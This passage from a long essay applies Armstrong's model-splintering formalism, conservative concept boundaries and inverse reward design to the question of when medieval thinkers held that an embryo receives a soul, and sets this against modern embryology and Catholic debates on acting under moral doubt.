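| Own power of development | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Settled individuality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Organ form | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Felt movement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Organs needed for thought | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The criteria are nested, so any case with a 1 in one row also has a 1 in every row above it. They are nested because an ordinary embryo acquires the five features in a fixed order and keeps them. Many embryos direct their own development but have no cerebral cortex, while none has a cerebral cortex without directing its own development. In Armstrong's pictures of digits, by contrast, either feature can occur without the other. The order in which features appear can break down in unusual pregnancies. For example, a paralysed fetus might have the organs needed for thought although its mother never felt it move.

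All five criteria agree only on week 24. The other five cases are contested, meaning that at least two criteria give different answers. The fraction of contested cases, five out of six, depends on which cases are in the table, so it does not measure how ambiguous the concept is in general. Adding weeks 28, 32 and 36 would make it five out of nine, while adding three more days from the first fortnight instead would make it eight out of nine.

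The rows are nested, so the number of contested cases depends only on the first and last rows. Removing settled individuality and felt movement, which have the weakest support, still leaves five contested cases, but removing own power reduces the number to three.

The date of the last row matters as well, and the people who care about it disagree by months:

- Donceel requires a brain structure that appears between the third and fourth months of pregnancy, according to Payne, in *Would Aquinas Change His Mind on Hominization Today?*. That would make week 17 unanimous and leave four contested cases.
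- Pasnau (2003), in *Souls and the Beginning of Life (A Reply to Haldane and Lee)*, would count abortion as murder only after roughly the middle of the second trimester. That falls shortly after week 17 from fertilization, so the row stays the same.
- Haldane and Lee say that the brain cannot support conceptual thought until some months after birth. That would put a 0 under week 24, and all six cases would be contested.

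Haldane and Lee reject the criterion because their date for it implies that a six-week-old baby is not yet a human being. Week 24 stays in the table because the criterion requires only organs that could soon support thinking, and the connections between the senses and the cortex are a plausible minimum for that.

### What the stated reasons add

So far, the learner has used little more than Aquinas's verdicts, which is unfair to him because he also gave reasons. A reason names the property that the judge thought relevant, so it applies to cases he never considered, while a verdict rules out only the criteria that get one case wrong. One clear reason might therefore fix the criterion where twelve verdicts cannot.

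Aquinas's reason, that the rational soul needs a suitably organized body, does narrow the candidate criteria. It rules out elapsed time even without the case of Christ. It also counts against felt movement, which is something a body does rather than a way it is organized, and against settled individuality, since a body that can no longer split could still have no organs. The remaining criteria are own power, organ form and the organs needed for thought.

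The reason does not single out one of these three, because "suitably organized" can mean more than one thing. The definition of the soul that Aquinas took from Aristotle refers to an organic body that has life "potentially", and Eberl uses his own Spanish to distinguish two kinds of potentiality. He can speak it even when he is silent, and before he studied it he had the potential to learn it. If a suitable body needs the first kind of potential for thought, it needs organs that are ready for use. If the second kind is enough, an embryo that will build those organs by itself already qualifies. Haldane and Lee take the second view in *Rational Souls and the Beginning of Life (A Reply to Robert Pasnau)* (2003), their second article in the exchange, and find the required organization present from conception. In *Aquinas on the Beginning and End of Human Life*, Amerini (2015) thinks that the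 principal vital organs must have formed first, and that modern embryology would not have changed Aquinas's mind.

These readings correspond to the last, first and middle rows of the table. Even the sentence about having organs "in any way whatever" does not settle the matter. It clearly excludes a body with no organs of any kind, but a one-celled embryo has the means of making organs, and readers could disagree about whether that counts as having them in some way.

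Adding other writers' reasons does not help much. A learner that followed Augustine's reason about sensation might require the nerve connections of week 24, or only some earlier and simpler kind of feeling. Anselm's argument about damned souls does not identify any property of the embryo. Writers who agree on a verdict can give reasons that point to different criteria, so a learner that collects more reasons may end up with a longer list of possible criteria.

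### Ruling out artificial criteria

Someone might object that any finite set of verdicts fits endlessly many criteria, so it is no surprise that these verdicts fit several. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour, "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue. Similarly, one could say that a fetus has a soul when it has human organs, if the year is before 1700, and when it has a heartbeat from 1700 onwards. This criterion fits the medieval verdicts exactly as well as organ form does.

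The ambiguity among the five criteria is more serious than the ambiguity created by artificial criteria. Artificial criteria mention dates or particular cases, and nobody has a reason to think that the soul depends on those. The time criterion could fit the verdicts only as a list of this kind: forty days for males, ninety for females and none for a body formed by the Holy Spirit. A learner with even a mild preference for simple criteria would discard such a list. The same preference does not obviously favour own power over organ form, or organ form over the organs needed for thought. All three can be stated in a few words and have defenders who have read Aquinas closely.

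Four of the five criteria fit the verdicts alone, or all five if the learner does not know about the case of Christ. Aquinas's stated reason reduces the list to three. Those three include both the earliest and the latest criteria, so five of the six cases remain contested. A learner that had studied his explanations would understand much better why the organs mattered to him, but would still not know whether a frozen five-day-old embryo has a soul.

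## Detecting model splintering when the embryology changes

The five criteria conflict when applied to real embryos because of facts that biologists learned between the seventeenth and twentieth centuries. Armstrong designed his definition of model splintering to detect this kind of conflict. Before applying it, we need to know how each discovery changed the medieval picture of conception.

### The discoveries in order

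The first serious difficulty for Aristotle's theory came from dissection. The theory predicted a mass of curdling semen and blood in the womb after mating, but when William Harvey, physician to Charles I of England, cut open the king's recently mated deer, for weeks he found nothing there. In his 1651 book, he rejected the existence of this mass, which the father was supposed to shape, but he could not explain what semen did instead and compared its effect to contagion.

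In 1677 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek examined semen under a microscope he had made and saw huge numbers of swimming creatures with tails. Aquinas had attributed the formative power to frothy semen, but this observation distinguished the fluid from the creatures in it without showing which had that power. Leeuwenhoek thought that one of the creatures grew into the child while the woman merely fed it. Others took them for parasites. The observation also strengthened Aquinas's objection that souls in semen would go to waste, because if each creature had a soul, even a successful conception would waste millions.

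Around 1780 Lazzaro Spallanzani, an Italian priest, fitted male frogs with tight taffeta breeches. Their mates' eggs did not develop, but eggs that he dabbed with semen from the breeches did. He also found that semen lost its power to fertilize eggs when he filtered it, yet he still believed that the fluid fertilized them. Jean-Louis Prévost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas repeated the filtering in 1824 and concluded that fertilization depends on the sperm.

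Karl Ernst von Baer found the mammalian egg in 1827. He opened one of the small fluid-filled sacs in a dog's ovary, noticed a yellowish speck, and saw under the microscope that it was an egg. Anatomists had long suspected that mammals had eggs, and some had mistaken the sacs for eggs. Aristotle had described the woman's contribution to the fetus as menstrual blood, a secretion with no actual parts. Von Baer's discovery replaced it with a small organized body that existed before mating.

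In 1876 Oscar Hertwig published his observations of sea urchins, whose eggs are transparent and develop in seawater. Minutes after he added sperm, a second nucleus appeared near the edge of the egg, moved towards the egg's own nucleus and fused with it. He concluded that the second nucleus came from a single sperm. This was the first discovery to change an answer in the table of criteria and cases. Medieval writers thought that the father's semen worked on the embryo from outside for weeks. In Hertwig's account the father's contribution becomes part of the embryo within the hour, and nothing of his remains outside to shape it. The date at which the embryo has its own power of development therefore changed from about the fortieth day to the first. "Conception" could also now refer to mating, fertilization or, in mammals, implantation in the womb, which happen at different times.

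In 1891, Hans Driesch shook sea urchin embryos apart at the two-cell stage and found that a single cell could still grow into a complete, though smaller, larva. The power of development is therefore separate from individuality, since an early embryo can direct its own development before it is settled whether it will become one animal or two, as human identical twins also show.

Twentieth-century geneticists found that a fertilized egg has a new combination of its parents' DNA, which guides development continuously from one cell to an adult, with no later point at which an outside agent hands over control. But in 1988 Peter Braude and his colleagues reported that human embryos first use their own genes between the four-cell and eight-cell stages, on about the third day. Until then they rely on molecules that the egg made beforehand. Someone who requires an embryo to run on its own genes would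 change the answer for day 1 from yes to no.

The concept of movement also split in two. Ultrasound scans show the first movements in about the sixth week from fertilization, which happens to be close to Aristotle's forty days for a male. The woman doesn't feel them for another two months or more. A modern writer who says that the fetus "moves" has to choose between these two dates, which a medieval writer did not have to do.

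### How Armstrong defines splintering

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses to describe things, and E is the set of situations, or environments, that it covers. Q is a probability distribution connecting the features, so that Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that a situation in the group E₂ is also in the group E₁. In the example he gave on AXRP, F contains the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, E contains the ordinary conditions in which the ideal gas law holds, and Q is that law, which gives the temperature of a fixed amount of gas from its pressure and volume.

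A refinement is a second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, which covers at least the same situations and is better in some way, usually because it predicts more accurately. A more accurate gas law adds the size of the molecules to the features, so nitrogen and oxygen no longer behave identically in the model. A map called q links the two models by sending new situations to old ones. In this example, q ignores the size of the molecules, so it sends a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same pressure and temperature to the same old situation. Every old situation must have at least one new situation that maps to it, but the new model may also contain situations with no old counterpart. E*₀ is the set of new situations that have one.

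Values enter as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each old situation. For ensoulment the number is just a label, 1 for ensouled and 0 for not. A refactoring of R is a function R* on the new situations that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

A refactoring R* must give the same answer as R wherever a new situation has an old counterpart, and it can give any answer elsewhere. A refactoring is natural if someone can state it simply in terms of the new features. The refinement splinters R if several natural refactorings give different answers for a situation that is possible in the new model. Armstrong admits that "simply" is vague, and he treats splintering as a matter of degree.

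New features do not always cause splintering. Leeuwenhoek's discovery of swimming creatures in semen added a feature to the embryology, but nobody had to reconsider a verdict about a fetus, because the new feature did not distinguish an unformed fetus from a formed one.

### Applying the definition to ensoulment

The table applies the symbols to ensoulment. It leaves out unusual cases such as Christ's body and reduces the medieval model to two situations.

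| Symbol | Meaning for ensoulment |
|---|---|
| F | Age, human form, movement, and whether the father's semen is still building the body |
| E | An early embryo and a late fetus |
| Q | Form, movement and the end of the semen's work come at about the same time |
| R | 0 for the early embryo, 1 for the late fetus |
| F* | The five criteria as separate features |
| E* | The six cases |
| Q* | The five features appear in a fixed order over about 24 weeks |

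The obvious way to define the remaining piece, the map q, is by appearance, sending each real embryo to whatever a medieval observer would have taken it for. Days 1, 5 and 16 go to the early embryo, and day 60, week 17 and week 24 go to the late fetus. The map then reaches both old situations, as the definition requires. But all six cases have an old counterpart, so the equation fixes R* for every case. The only refactoring is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the row for organ form, and the concept has not splintered.

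That result comes too easily, because this map copies a medieval judge's label onto real embryos even though the belief behind it is false. A judge who accepted the usual theory believed that semen was still building the early embryo. Using the map therefore amounts to following the stricter method, which keeps every old label even after we learn that it rested on a mistake.

The alternative is to match situations by their features. The late fetus of the medieval model has human form, moves, and no longer needs the semen to build it. The case at week 24 matches this description and has all five features, so R* must give it a 1. The early embryo of the medieval model is menstrual blood that semen is shaping from outside. No such thing exists, so nothing in modern embryology maps to it. This means q does not reach every old situation, and modern embryology does not count as a refinement of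 medieval embryology. Matching by features shows the splintering, because the features no longer occur together, as expected. All five criteria are still available, but this matching provides no map, so the formal definition no longer applies. The appearance map satisfies the definition but shows no splintering.

### Correcting a model that was wrong

Armstrong had a similar problem with physics. Some of Newtonian mechanics' predictions are wrong, so it is not a less detailed description of the facts that relativity describes. *Generalised models*, a post in his series on the formalism, deals with this by replacing the map with a relation r, a list of pairs of corresponding old and new situations. One of the weaker conditions it considers is that every situation with a non-zero probability in either model has at least one counterpart with a non-zero probability in the other. A relation that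 meets this condition is called an imperfect morphism, and it can exist even when the two models assign different probabilities to the paired situations. Pairing embryos by appearance meets the condition, so this framework can represent the change in embryology as the correction of an error.

The same post defines a distance L(r), the smallest total change to the two sets of probabilities that would make them agree along the pairs. In an invented example, the probability that a pregnancy ends before the fetus has human form is 0.2 in the medieval model and 0.5 in the modern one, which includes losses too early for anyone to notice. The models differ by 0.3 on pregnancies that end early and by 0.3 on the rest, so L(r) is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) proposes this distance as a measure of how severe an ontology change is.

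He also shows how to divide the error between the models. For any number α from 0 to 1, there is a joint model that differs from the old one by αL(r) and from the new one by (1 − α)L(r). Setting α to 1 treats the new model as correct and assigns the whole error to the old one, which is the reasonable setting for embryology.

The distance does not measure whether the concept has become ambiguous. If the two models had expected the same share of early losses, L(r) would have been 0, no matter how wrong the theory of semen was or how many criteria fitted the verdicts. What matters for ensoulment is how the features change and relate to one another, and Armstrong acknowledges that L(r) does not depend on this.

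A second measure in *Generalised models* comes closer. It adds up the uncertainty in each feature and subtracts the uncertainty in all of them taken together, so it is zero when the features are independent and large when they always occur together. If the five criteria were all absent in one medieval situation and all present in the other, and the two were equally likely, each feature would have one bit of uncertainty and so would the whole set. The measure would be 5 − 1 = 4 bits. In the modern table, with the six cases equally likely, the separate uncertainties add up to about 3.5 bits and the joint uncertainty is about 2.3, so the measure falls to about 1.2. One bit of the fall comes from own power, which every case now has. The figures depend on which cases are in the table, but they show that the features are much less dependent on one another than they were.

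None of this specifies how to carry the label R across an imperfect correspondence. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a category theorist, makes the related complaint that the formalism is hard to build on because Armstrong has not sufficiently specified which transformations count as morphisms. The ensoulment case supports this complaint, because the concept splinters under one choice of correspondence but not under another. Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism might be too general, and that he did not know whether it was useful except as a tool for thinking.

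Armstrong seems to want model splintering to cover theories that turned out to be false. His slides for a Topos Institute talk, *“Generalised” models*, begin a list of splintering physical models with Aristotle's elements, natural motions and celestial spheres. The spheres don't exist, just as semen doesn't shape menstrual blood.

A workable repair is to translate features instead of situations, as the table of criteria and cases did. A criterion has to fit the old verdict given what the judge believed, and it is then applied to the real embryo to get the new answer, so the medieval embryo needs no real counterpart. Ensoulment does splinter under this version, because five features that could have justified the same verdicts now give different answers (days 1, 5, 16 and 60, and week 17). This modifies Armstrong's definition, though, and someone who insists on the original may conclude that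 the label just follows organ form.

### New cases and changes of model

One commenter on Armstrong's work objected that he treated encountering a new case and changing the model as the same event. Suppose a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour. It will then misclassify a white cat, but its features and probabilities will be the same as before. A system that adds a feature to its own description of the world has changed its model, and this can happen without a new case.

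Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since insights about one might apply to the other. The commenter replied that the two call for different prevention. Controlling the environment or watching for unusual inputs can guard against new cases, but guarding against changes of model requires work on how the system learns. They agreed that the remedies might be much the same once a problem had occurred. On AXRP, Armstrong placed all such changes on a continuum from a car painted a new colour to a change of ontology.

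The discovery of fertilization changed the model of how pregnancy begins, but pregnancies in 1877 were no different from those in 1875. An AI system that monitored only its inputs would have detected nothing unusual in the cases it was given, such as pregnant women, penitents and miscarriages. To detect the splintering, it would have had to check its concept of the soul whenever its model of biology changed.

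Frozen embryos, by contrast, were a new case. Embryologists already understood five-day-old embryos well when clinics began freezing embryos for patients in the 1980s, but nobody had yet had to decide what to do with a frozen one. Political change can produce new cases too. In his slides, Armstrong gives the example of someone in the 1980s who was Croatian, a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. That person could combine the three loyalties until Yugoslavia broke up, which separated them without any new discovery.

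The order in which a system checks its concepts can also hide a splintering. Suppose a learner sees only red cubes and blue eggs, and can detect only colour. If its job is to count the red cubes, it will learn to count red things, and when it later becomes able to detect shapes it will go on counting red things without detecting any ambiguity. If it had gone back to its original examples, it would have found that "cube" fitted them equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends checking for splintering against a model of the original training examples rather than the latest version of the concept. A church lawyer of 1700 who had already settled on human form would have noticed no splintering in 1876, since fertilization does not alter when a fetus has human form. Only someone who returned to the medieval verdicts would have found that the criterion of having its own power of development fitted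 them too.

### How unlabelled embryos separate the features

In Armstrong's double-digit problem, the learner identified the top and bottom digits as the two features from the unlabelled pictures. He added on AXRP that a different batch would give a different result. If the left and right halves of the top digit varied separately, the learner would identify those halves as the features. So the unlabelled data determine which extensions are worth considering, before anyone chooses among them.

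Embryologists have supplied several such batches. Ordinary pregnancies separate the five criteria by date, but always in the same order, so they never show a later feature without the earlier ones. Rarer cases can do this or divide a criterion further:

- In a complete hydatidiform mole, sperm fertilizes an egg that has lost its own chromosomes. The result is a growth of placental tissue with no fetus, so fertilization has occurred without the power to develop a human body.
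- A fetus with anencephaly lacks most of its cerebral hemispheres. It can have a recognizably human body and move, but it will never have the organs needed for thought.
- Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, developed from an emptied egg into which scientists had put the nucleus of an adult cell. She had her own power of development although no sperm had fertilized the egg.

A learner that had seen only healthy pregnancies would probably treat "fertilized" and "develops by its own power" as one feature. A learner that had also studied molar pregnancies and clones would list the two features separately and have six criteria to consider, even though it had no more information about souls than the first learner.

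Features that never vary are more troublesome, because the learner has no reason to notice them. Every ordinary fetus in the medieval verdicts was in a womb or had recently come out of one, so a learner couldn't tell from those verdicts whether being in a womb was part of the concept. Armstrong's remedy is to add a penalty for situations unlike the training examples, such as log Q(e), which becomes more negative as the situation e becomes less probable under the old model. A frozen embryo had a probability of zero in 1270, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the penalty would need a floor. Even with a floor, he thinks it is almost certainly too restrictive to use as it stands. A medical system with this penalty would penalize every harmless difference between a patient and a thirteenth-century woman.

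### Choosing the simplest criterion

As an extension rule, splintering first flags the five contested cases. Deciding any of them requires choosing the most natural refactoring, meaning the one that can be stated most simply in the new model's features. Armstrong points out that much depends on how the new model defines those features. For instance, it might record the temperature itself or only its difference from a standard value, and a rule that is short in terms of one feature can be long in terms of the other.

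Embryos are a more serious example. Geneticists have a short term for the fertilized egg, "zygote", and can describe an embryo's own power of development as what a zygote has from the start. To describe the organs needed for thought, they would have to specify which cells, with which active genes, must be connected to which others. Neuroscientists can state a criterion for those organs in a few words, using "thalamocortical connections", their name for the nerve fibres that bring signals from the senses to the cortex, but they would need a longer explanation of why a cell with no nervous system should count. The criterion based on fertilization is therefore shorter in the terms of genetics, and the one based on the brain is shorter in the terms of neuroscience.

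Goodman's invented colours raise the same difficulty. "Grue" seems artificial because we define it with a date, but people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". No science uses "grue", so an AI system can safely ignore it. But genetics and neuroscience are both established sciences, and a system that had learned modern biology would have the vocabulary of both.

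Pooling the two vocabularies does not break the tie, because each criterion then has a short name. A theorem about description length doesn't help much either. It states that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount, which depends only on the two languages. That amount is unimportant when the body of evidence is very large, but with twelve verdicts and definitions a few words long, it can easily exceed the difference between the candidates.

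We could also take a weighted average of the criteria, with weights that add up to 1. The average agrees with any old verdict on which all five criteria agree, so it is also a refactoring. With equal weights, day 5 would score 0.2 and day 60 would score 0.6. But the medieval soul was either present or absent, so someone has to choose the score at which it counts as present. Since the criteria are nested, any such cutoff reproduces one of the five original rows. With equal weights, a cutoff of 0.5 gives organ form, and a cutoff of 0.9 gives the organs needed for thought. Mixing the criteria therefore only replaces the choice of criterion with a choice of weights and cutoff.

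The table shows the rule's verdicts under three vocabularies, and the result when nobody has chosen one. It includes medieval anatomy because "formed" and "unformed" were already ordinary terms there.

| Vocabulary | Simplest criterion | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 16 | Day 60 | Week 17, movement felt | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Own power of development | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
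| Medieval anatomy | Organ form | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuroscience | Organs needed for thought | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None chosen | None | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | 1 |

A designer who wanted a particular answer about frozen embryos could get it by choosing which textbook to train the system on, without mentioning embryos or souls. The system would then report that it had picked the simplest extension of the medieval concept, which would be true relative to its vocabulary. The last row most fairly describes what the rule achieves without outside help.

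The simplest criterion might also be wrong. Another commenter imagined a factory that sorts two kinds of object and keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The natural extension of the sorting rule would send the display pieces down the line with the rest. People may similarly have good reasons to treat an embryo in a freezer differently from one in a womb, and a rule that always prefers the simplest criterion would discard that distinction.

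Armstrong puts more weight on detecting splintering than on resolving it by simplicity. He suggests that a system whose reward function has splintered should become more conservative or ask for human feedback. Neither response requires the system to decide which criterion is simplest.

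## Extending the concept conservatively

A system that has found several extensions of "has a human soul" could put off choosing between them and act on the most cautious one. This is sensible when one kind of mistake is clearly worse than the other. It is hard to apply to embryos and fetuses, because wrongly denying that one has a soul and wrongly asserting that it does can each lead to a death.

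### Drawing a narrow boundary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, suggested that AI systems should learn narrow concepts. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining such ideas, describes the task as drawing a simple boundary around the positive examples of a concept while letting in as few other things as possible.

Suppose a person has a numerical concept in mind and tells the system that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of it, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is simple, but it lets in infinitely many new numbers. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" lets in only five, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" only three. The list "3, 5, 13 and 19" lets in none, but it isn't simple, and a system that used it could never recognize a new instance.

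Yudkowsky wanted narrow concepts for systems that search hard for ways to reach a goal. If an AI system learned to produce smiles from pictures of smiling people, the simplest concept that fitted the pictures might also cover microscopic smiley faces, and the system could make far more of those. A narrower concept would cover only smiles on living human heads. A system that has seen five good burritos should make a sixth that closely resembles them, and so leave out botulinum toxin even if nobody has shown it a poisoned burrito.

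This much caution is reasonable when making burritos. Rejecting a good burrito wastes some food, whereas serving a poisonous one may kill somebody, and the system can avoid doubtful burritos because it chooses what to make. A judge or doctor has to decide about the embryo in the case at hand, and either decision may be a serious mistake.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues apply similar caution to choosing actions. They assume that a designer who writes a reward function has particular environments in mind, so the function is only evidence of what she wants elsewhere. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, and she forgets that lava exists. On that map, a function that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she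 wrote, so the robot should consider both equally likely to be what she meant. Similarly, a learner with several criteria that fit the medieval verdicts can't use those verdicts to choose between them.

The reward for a path ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) records how much of each terrain the path crosses and w gives the weight of each terrain. If Alice's true weights are w*, the probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

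exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]).

The expectation E covers the paths that the robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃, and β is larger for a better designer. None of those paths crosses lava, so the lava weight in w* makes no difference. The robot reasons backwards to a set of weights w₁, w₂, … that Alice might have meant, and chooses the path with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of (min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)).

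In simulations with lava on 5% of the test map, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed Alice's weights literally. This held even when it had no lava detector and received only fifty raw readings for each square. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched during training gave different readings for lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors registered as the target.

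Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the robot avoids good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold. They also point out that worst-case planning depends on which outcome counts as zero. Suppose a scientist must decide whether to use a five-day-old embryo in research, and that using it is 10 units worse than leaving it alone if it has a soul, and 1 unit better if it does not.

| What counts as zero | Worst case if used | Worst case if left alone | Choice |
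|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving it alone | −10 | 0 | Leave it alone |
| Using it | 0 | −1 | Use it |

The embryo and the values are the same in both rows. In general, the action with a value of zero wins unless the alternative is better under every set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average features of its training paths, and the other paths open to it. The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which extends the method, also lists comparing with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

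The scientist could avoid the arbitrary zero by asking how much worse each action might turn out than the other. Using the embryo might be worse by 10 and leaving it alone might be worse by 1, so she should leave it alone. But the result now depends on the first loss being larger than the second, which is a moral judgment she cannot get from embryology or the old verdicts.

### Two labels, two answers

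The medieval verdicts include positive examples of two opposite labels. Aquinas's formed fetus is an example of "ensouled", and Augustine's unformed fetus is an example of "not a homicide to destroy". A conservative learner applies a label to a new case only if every criterion that fits the verdicts supports doing so.

The learner applies "ensouled" only when all five criteria imply that a soul is present. Only week 24 qualifies, so the result matches the latest criterion, the organs needed for thought. The learner applies "not a homicide to destroy" only when all five imply that no soul is present. No case qualifies, because even a fertilized cell meets the earliest criterion, having its own power of development, so the learner treats every embryo as ensouled. Caution about "ensouled" therefore takes the minimum of the five answers for each case, and caution about "not a homicide to destroy"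 takes the maximum. In the table, 1 means that the learner treats the embryo as ensouled.

| Label extended conservatively | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 16 | Day 60 | Week 17, movement felt | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ensouled" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Not a homicide to destroy" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows satisfy the instruction to add as few new positives as possible, but the designer has to choose the label first. The conflict arises only because the learner corrects the judges' beliefs about semen. If it kept the medieval labels on real embryos, including the mistaken ones, both labels would produce the row for organ form.

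In Armstrong's version of conservatism, a system's caution increases with the amount of splintering. He complains that the settings in other cautious designs give little guidance on how cautious to be. One simple measure of splintering is the number of pairs of criteria that give different answers about a case. If k of the five criteria give a yes, there are k(5 − k) such pairs, which comes to 4, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0 for the six cases. The system would be most cautious on days 16 and 60 and not at all cautious at week 24. But swapping every yes and no leaves these numbers unchanged, so they can't be used to decide which label to be cautious about.

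Which way of extending the concept is conservative depends on the decision. Under the Greek Exodus, a judge who wrongly thought a fetus was formed would sentence a man to death for causing a miscarriage. Under Antoninus's exception for saving the mother, someone who was wrong about whether the soul had arrived might either let her die needlessly or kill a child.

A commenter on the Arbital page suggested that a conservative concept is roughly what an ordinary classifier would learn if a false positive were 100 times worse than a false negative. Such a classifier applies a label only when the probability that the label is correct is above 100/101, or about 99%. If the five criteria are equally likely, an embryo at day 60 has a 60% chance of being ensouled, so neither "ensouled" nor "not a homicide to destroy" would apply. A doctor who has to act at day 60 still needs to decide which mistake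 is 100 times worse.

### Safer and probable opinions

Catholic moral theologians argued about such decisions for centuries. In 1189 Pope Clement III considered the case of a priest who had struck a member of his household with a belt. A knife slipped from its sheath and wounded the man. He recovered for some time, but then fell more seriously ill and died, and nobody was sure whether the wound had killed him. Clement replied that in doubtful matters we should choose the safer path. He barred the priest from the higher ministries unless it became clear that the illness, not the wound, had caused the death.

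Tutiorism, from the Latin for "safer", makes this a general rule. When opinions differ about whether a law forbids an act, a person must follow the opinion that avoids any risk of sin. Probabilism allows a person to follow the permissive opinion if it is solidly probable, even if the strict opinion is more probable. Tauer (1984) explains in *The Tradition of Probabilism and the Moral Status of the Early Embryo* that "probable" here means supported by good and solid reasons, so opposite opinions can both be probable. Other theologians took positions in between.

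| System | When a person may follow the permissive opinion |
|---|---|
| Strict tutiorism, or rigorism | Not even when it is the most probable opinion |
| Probabiliorism | When it is more probable than the strict opinion |
| Equiprobabilism | When it is at least about as probable |
| Probabilism | When it is solidly probable, even if less so than the strict opinion |

Pope Alexander VIII condemned rigorism in 1690. The Church let theologians teach the other three systems without making any of them official.

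A strict tutiorist must treat all six cases as ensouled, because according to one serious opinion the soul is present from day 1. A probabilist who considers all five criteria solidly probable may treat an embryo as lacking a soul whenever any one of them allows it, so only the week 24 case must be treated as ensouled. The two systems therefore give the same rows as the two labels. These results concern only whether abortion was homicide, not whether early abortion was a sin.

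Even probabilists made an exception when someone's life might be in danger. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes must not shoot if he doesn't know whether it is an animal or a person. A druggist who suspects that one of several similar bottles contains poison must not dispense from them. Moralists called these "doubts of fact", or doubts about the circumstances of an act. Many reserved probabilism for "doubts of law", which concern whether a rule exists or how far it extends.

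### The argument from doubt

The best-known application of the safer course to embryos is in the *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974), issued by the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine. The declaration expressly left open when the soul arrives. It noted that some authors put this at the first instant and others no earlier than implantation, and it denied that science could decide between them. But it held that even if someone doubted whether an embryo was already a person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder". It argued that it was enough for the soul's presence to be probable, and that nobody could ever prove the contrary.

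The Congregation also argued that even if the soul arrives late, the embryo is already a human life preparing for a soul. This argument does not depend on doubt, so a successful objection to the argument from doubt would not refute the Congregation's whole case.

Żuradzki (2014), in *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation*, restates the argument from doubt as decision theory. If p is the probability that an embryo has the moral status of an adult, and V is how bad it is to kill a being with that status, the expected badness of destroying the embryo is pV. If V is infinite, or large enough, this outweighs any ordinary benefit, however small p is. The Congregation could therefore be certain about what to do without knowing whether the embryo has a soul.

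Żuradzki accepts the argument when we lose nothing by leaving the embryo alone. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that killing an organism is morally neutral and a 1% chance that it is wrong should not kill it for no reason. By the same reasoning, nobody should destroy embryos for fun. But supporters of embryo research think that abandoning it could let thousands of people die of diseases it might have cured. They therefore see refusing to use the embryo as a moral risk too, like the robot's avoidance of the pot of gold. To weigh the two risks, we would need a common scale for moral views that measure wrongness differently, and Żuradzki thinks no neutral scale exists.

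Ted Lockhart proposed such a scale, which treats the worst available act as equally bad on every moral view and the best as equally good. If one view forbids using the embryo and the other requires it, the stakes on this scale are equal, so the scientist should follow whichever view is more probable, much as a probabiliorist would. Żuradzki rejects this because the views disagree about how serious the wrong is. If embryos are persons, killing them for research is among the worst things anyone can do, whereas supporters of research can think of many acts worse than abandoning it. Lockhart also assumes that only moral reasons count. In *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011), Moller raises the objection that a woman may think abortion unlikely to be wrong and have strong personal reasons for one, so advice based only on moral reasons does not help her much.

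The Congregation's best reply is that a prohibition on killing is not one more value to weigh against others. Doctors may not kill one adult patient for research, even if the research would save thousands. This is a good reply if the embryo is certainly a person. The two sides disagree about whether the prohibition keeps its full force when the embryo is only possibly a person.

Tauer objects that the argument from doubt would protect too many beings. Nobody can prove that the law against killing excludes pigs, chimpanzees or dolphins, and a mature dolphin shows more evidence of reason than a fertilized egg. The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar argument for giving pigs the benefit of the doubt. Yet Tauer knows of no Catholic moralist who would forbid killing every being that might have a right to life. In 2008 the Congregation also applied the argument from doubt to embryo-like entities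 that scientists might create without fertilization, and Żuradzki thinks it could extend to single cells from an early embryo if they might develop into a second embryo.

### A doubt of fact or a doubt of law

Tauer mainly argues that the Congregation chose the wrong category of doubt. The moralists' examples of factual doubt all concern things someone could in principle check, such as whether a bottle contains poison. Nobody can check whether an embryo has a soul, as the Congregation acknowledged. She considers ensoulment a theoretical question that matters here only because its answer determines how far "Thou shalt not kill" extends. A doubt about how far a law extends is a doubt of law, so probabilism can apply.

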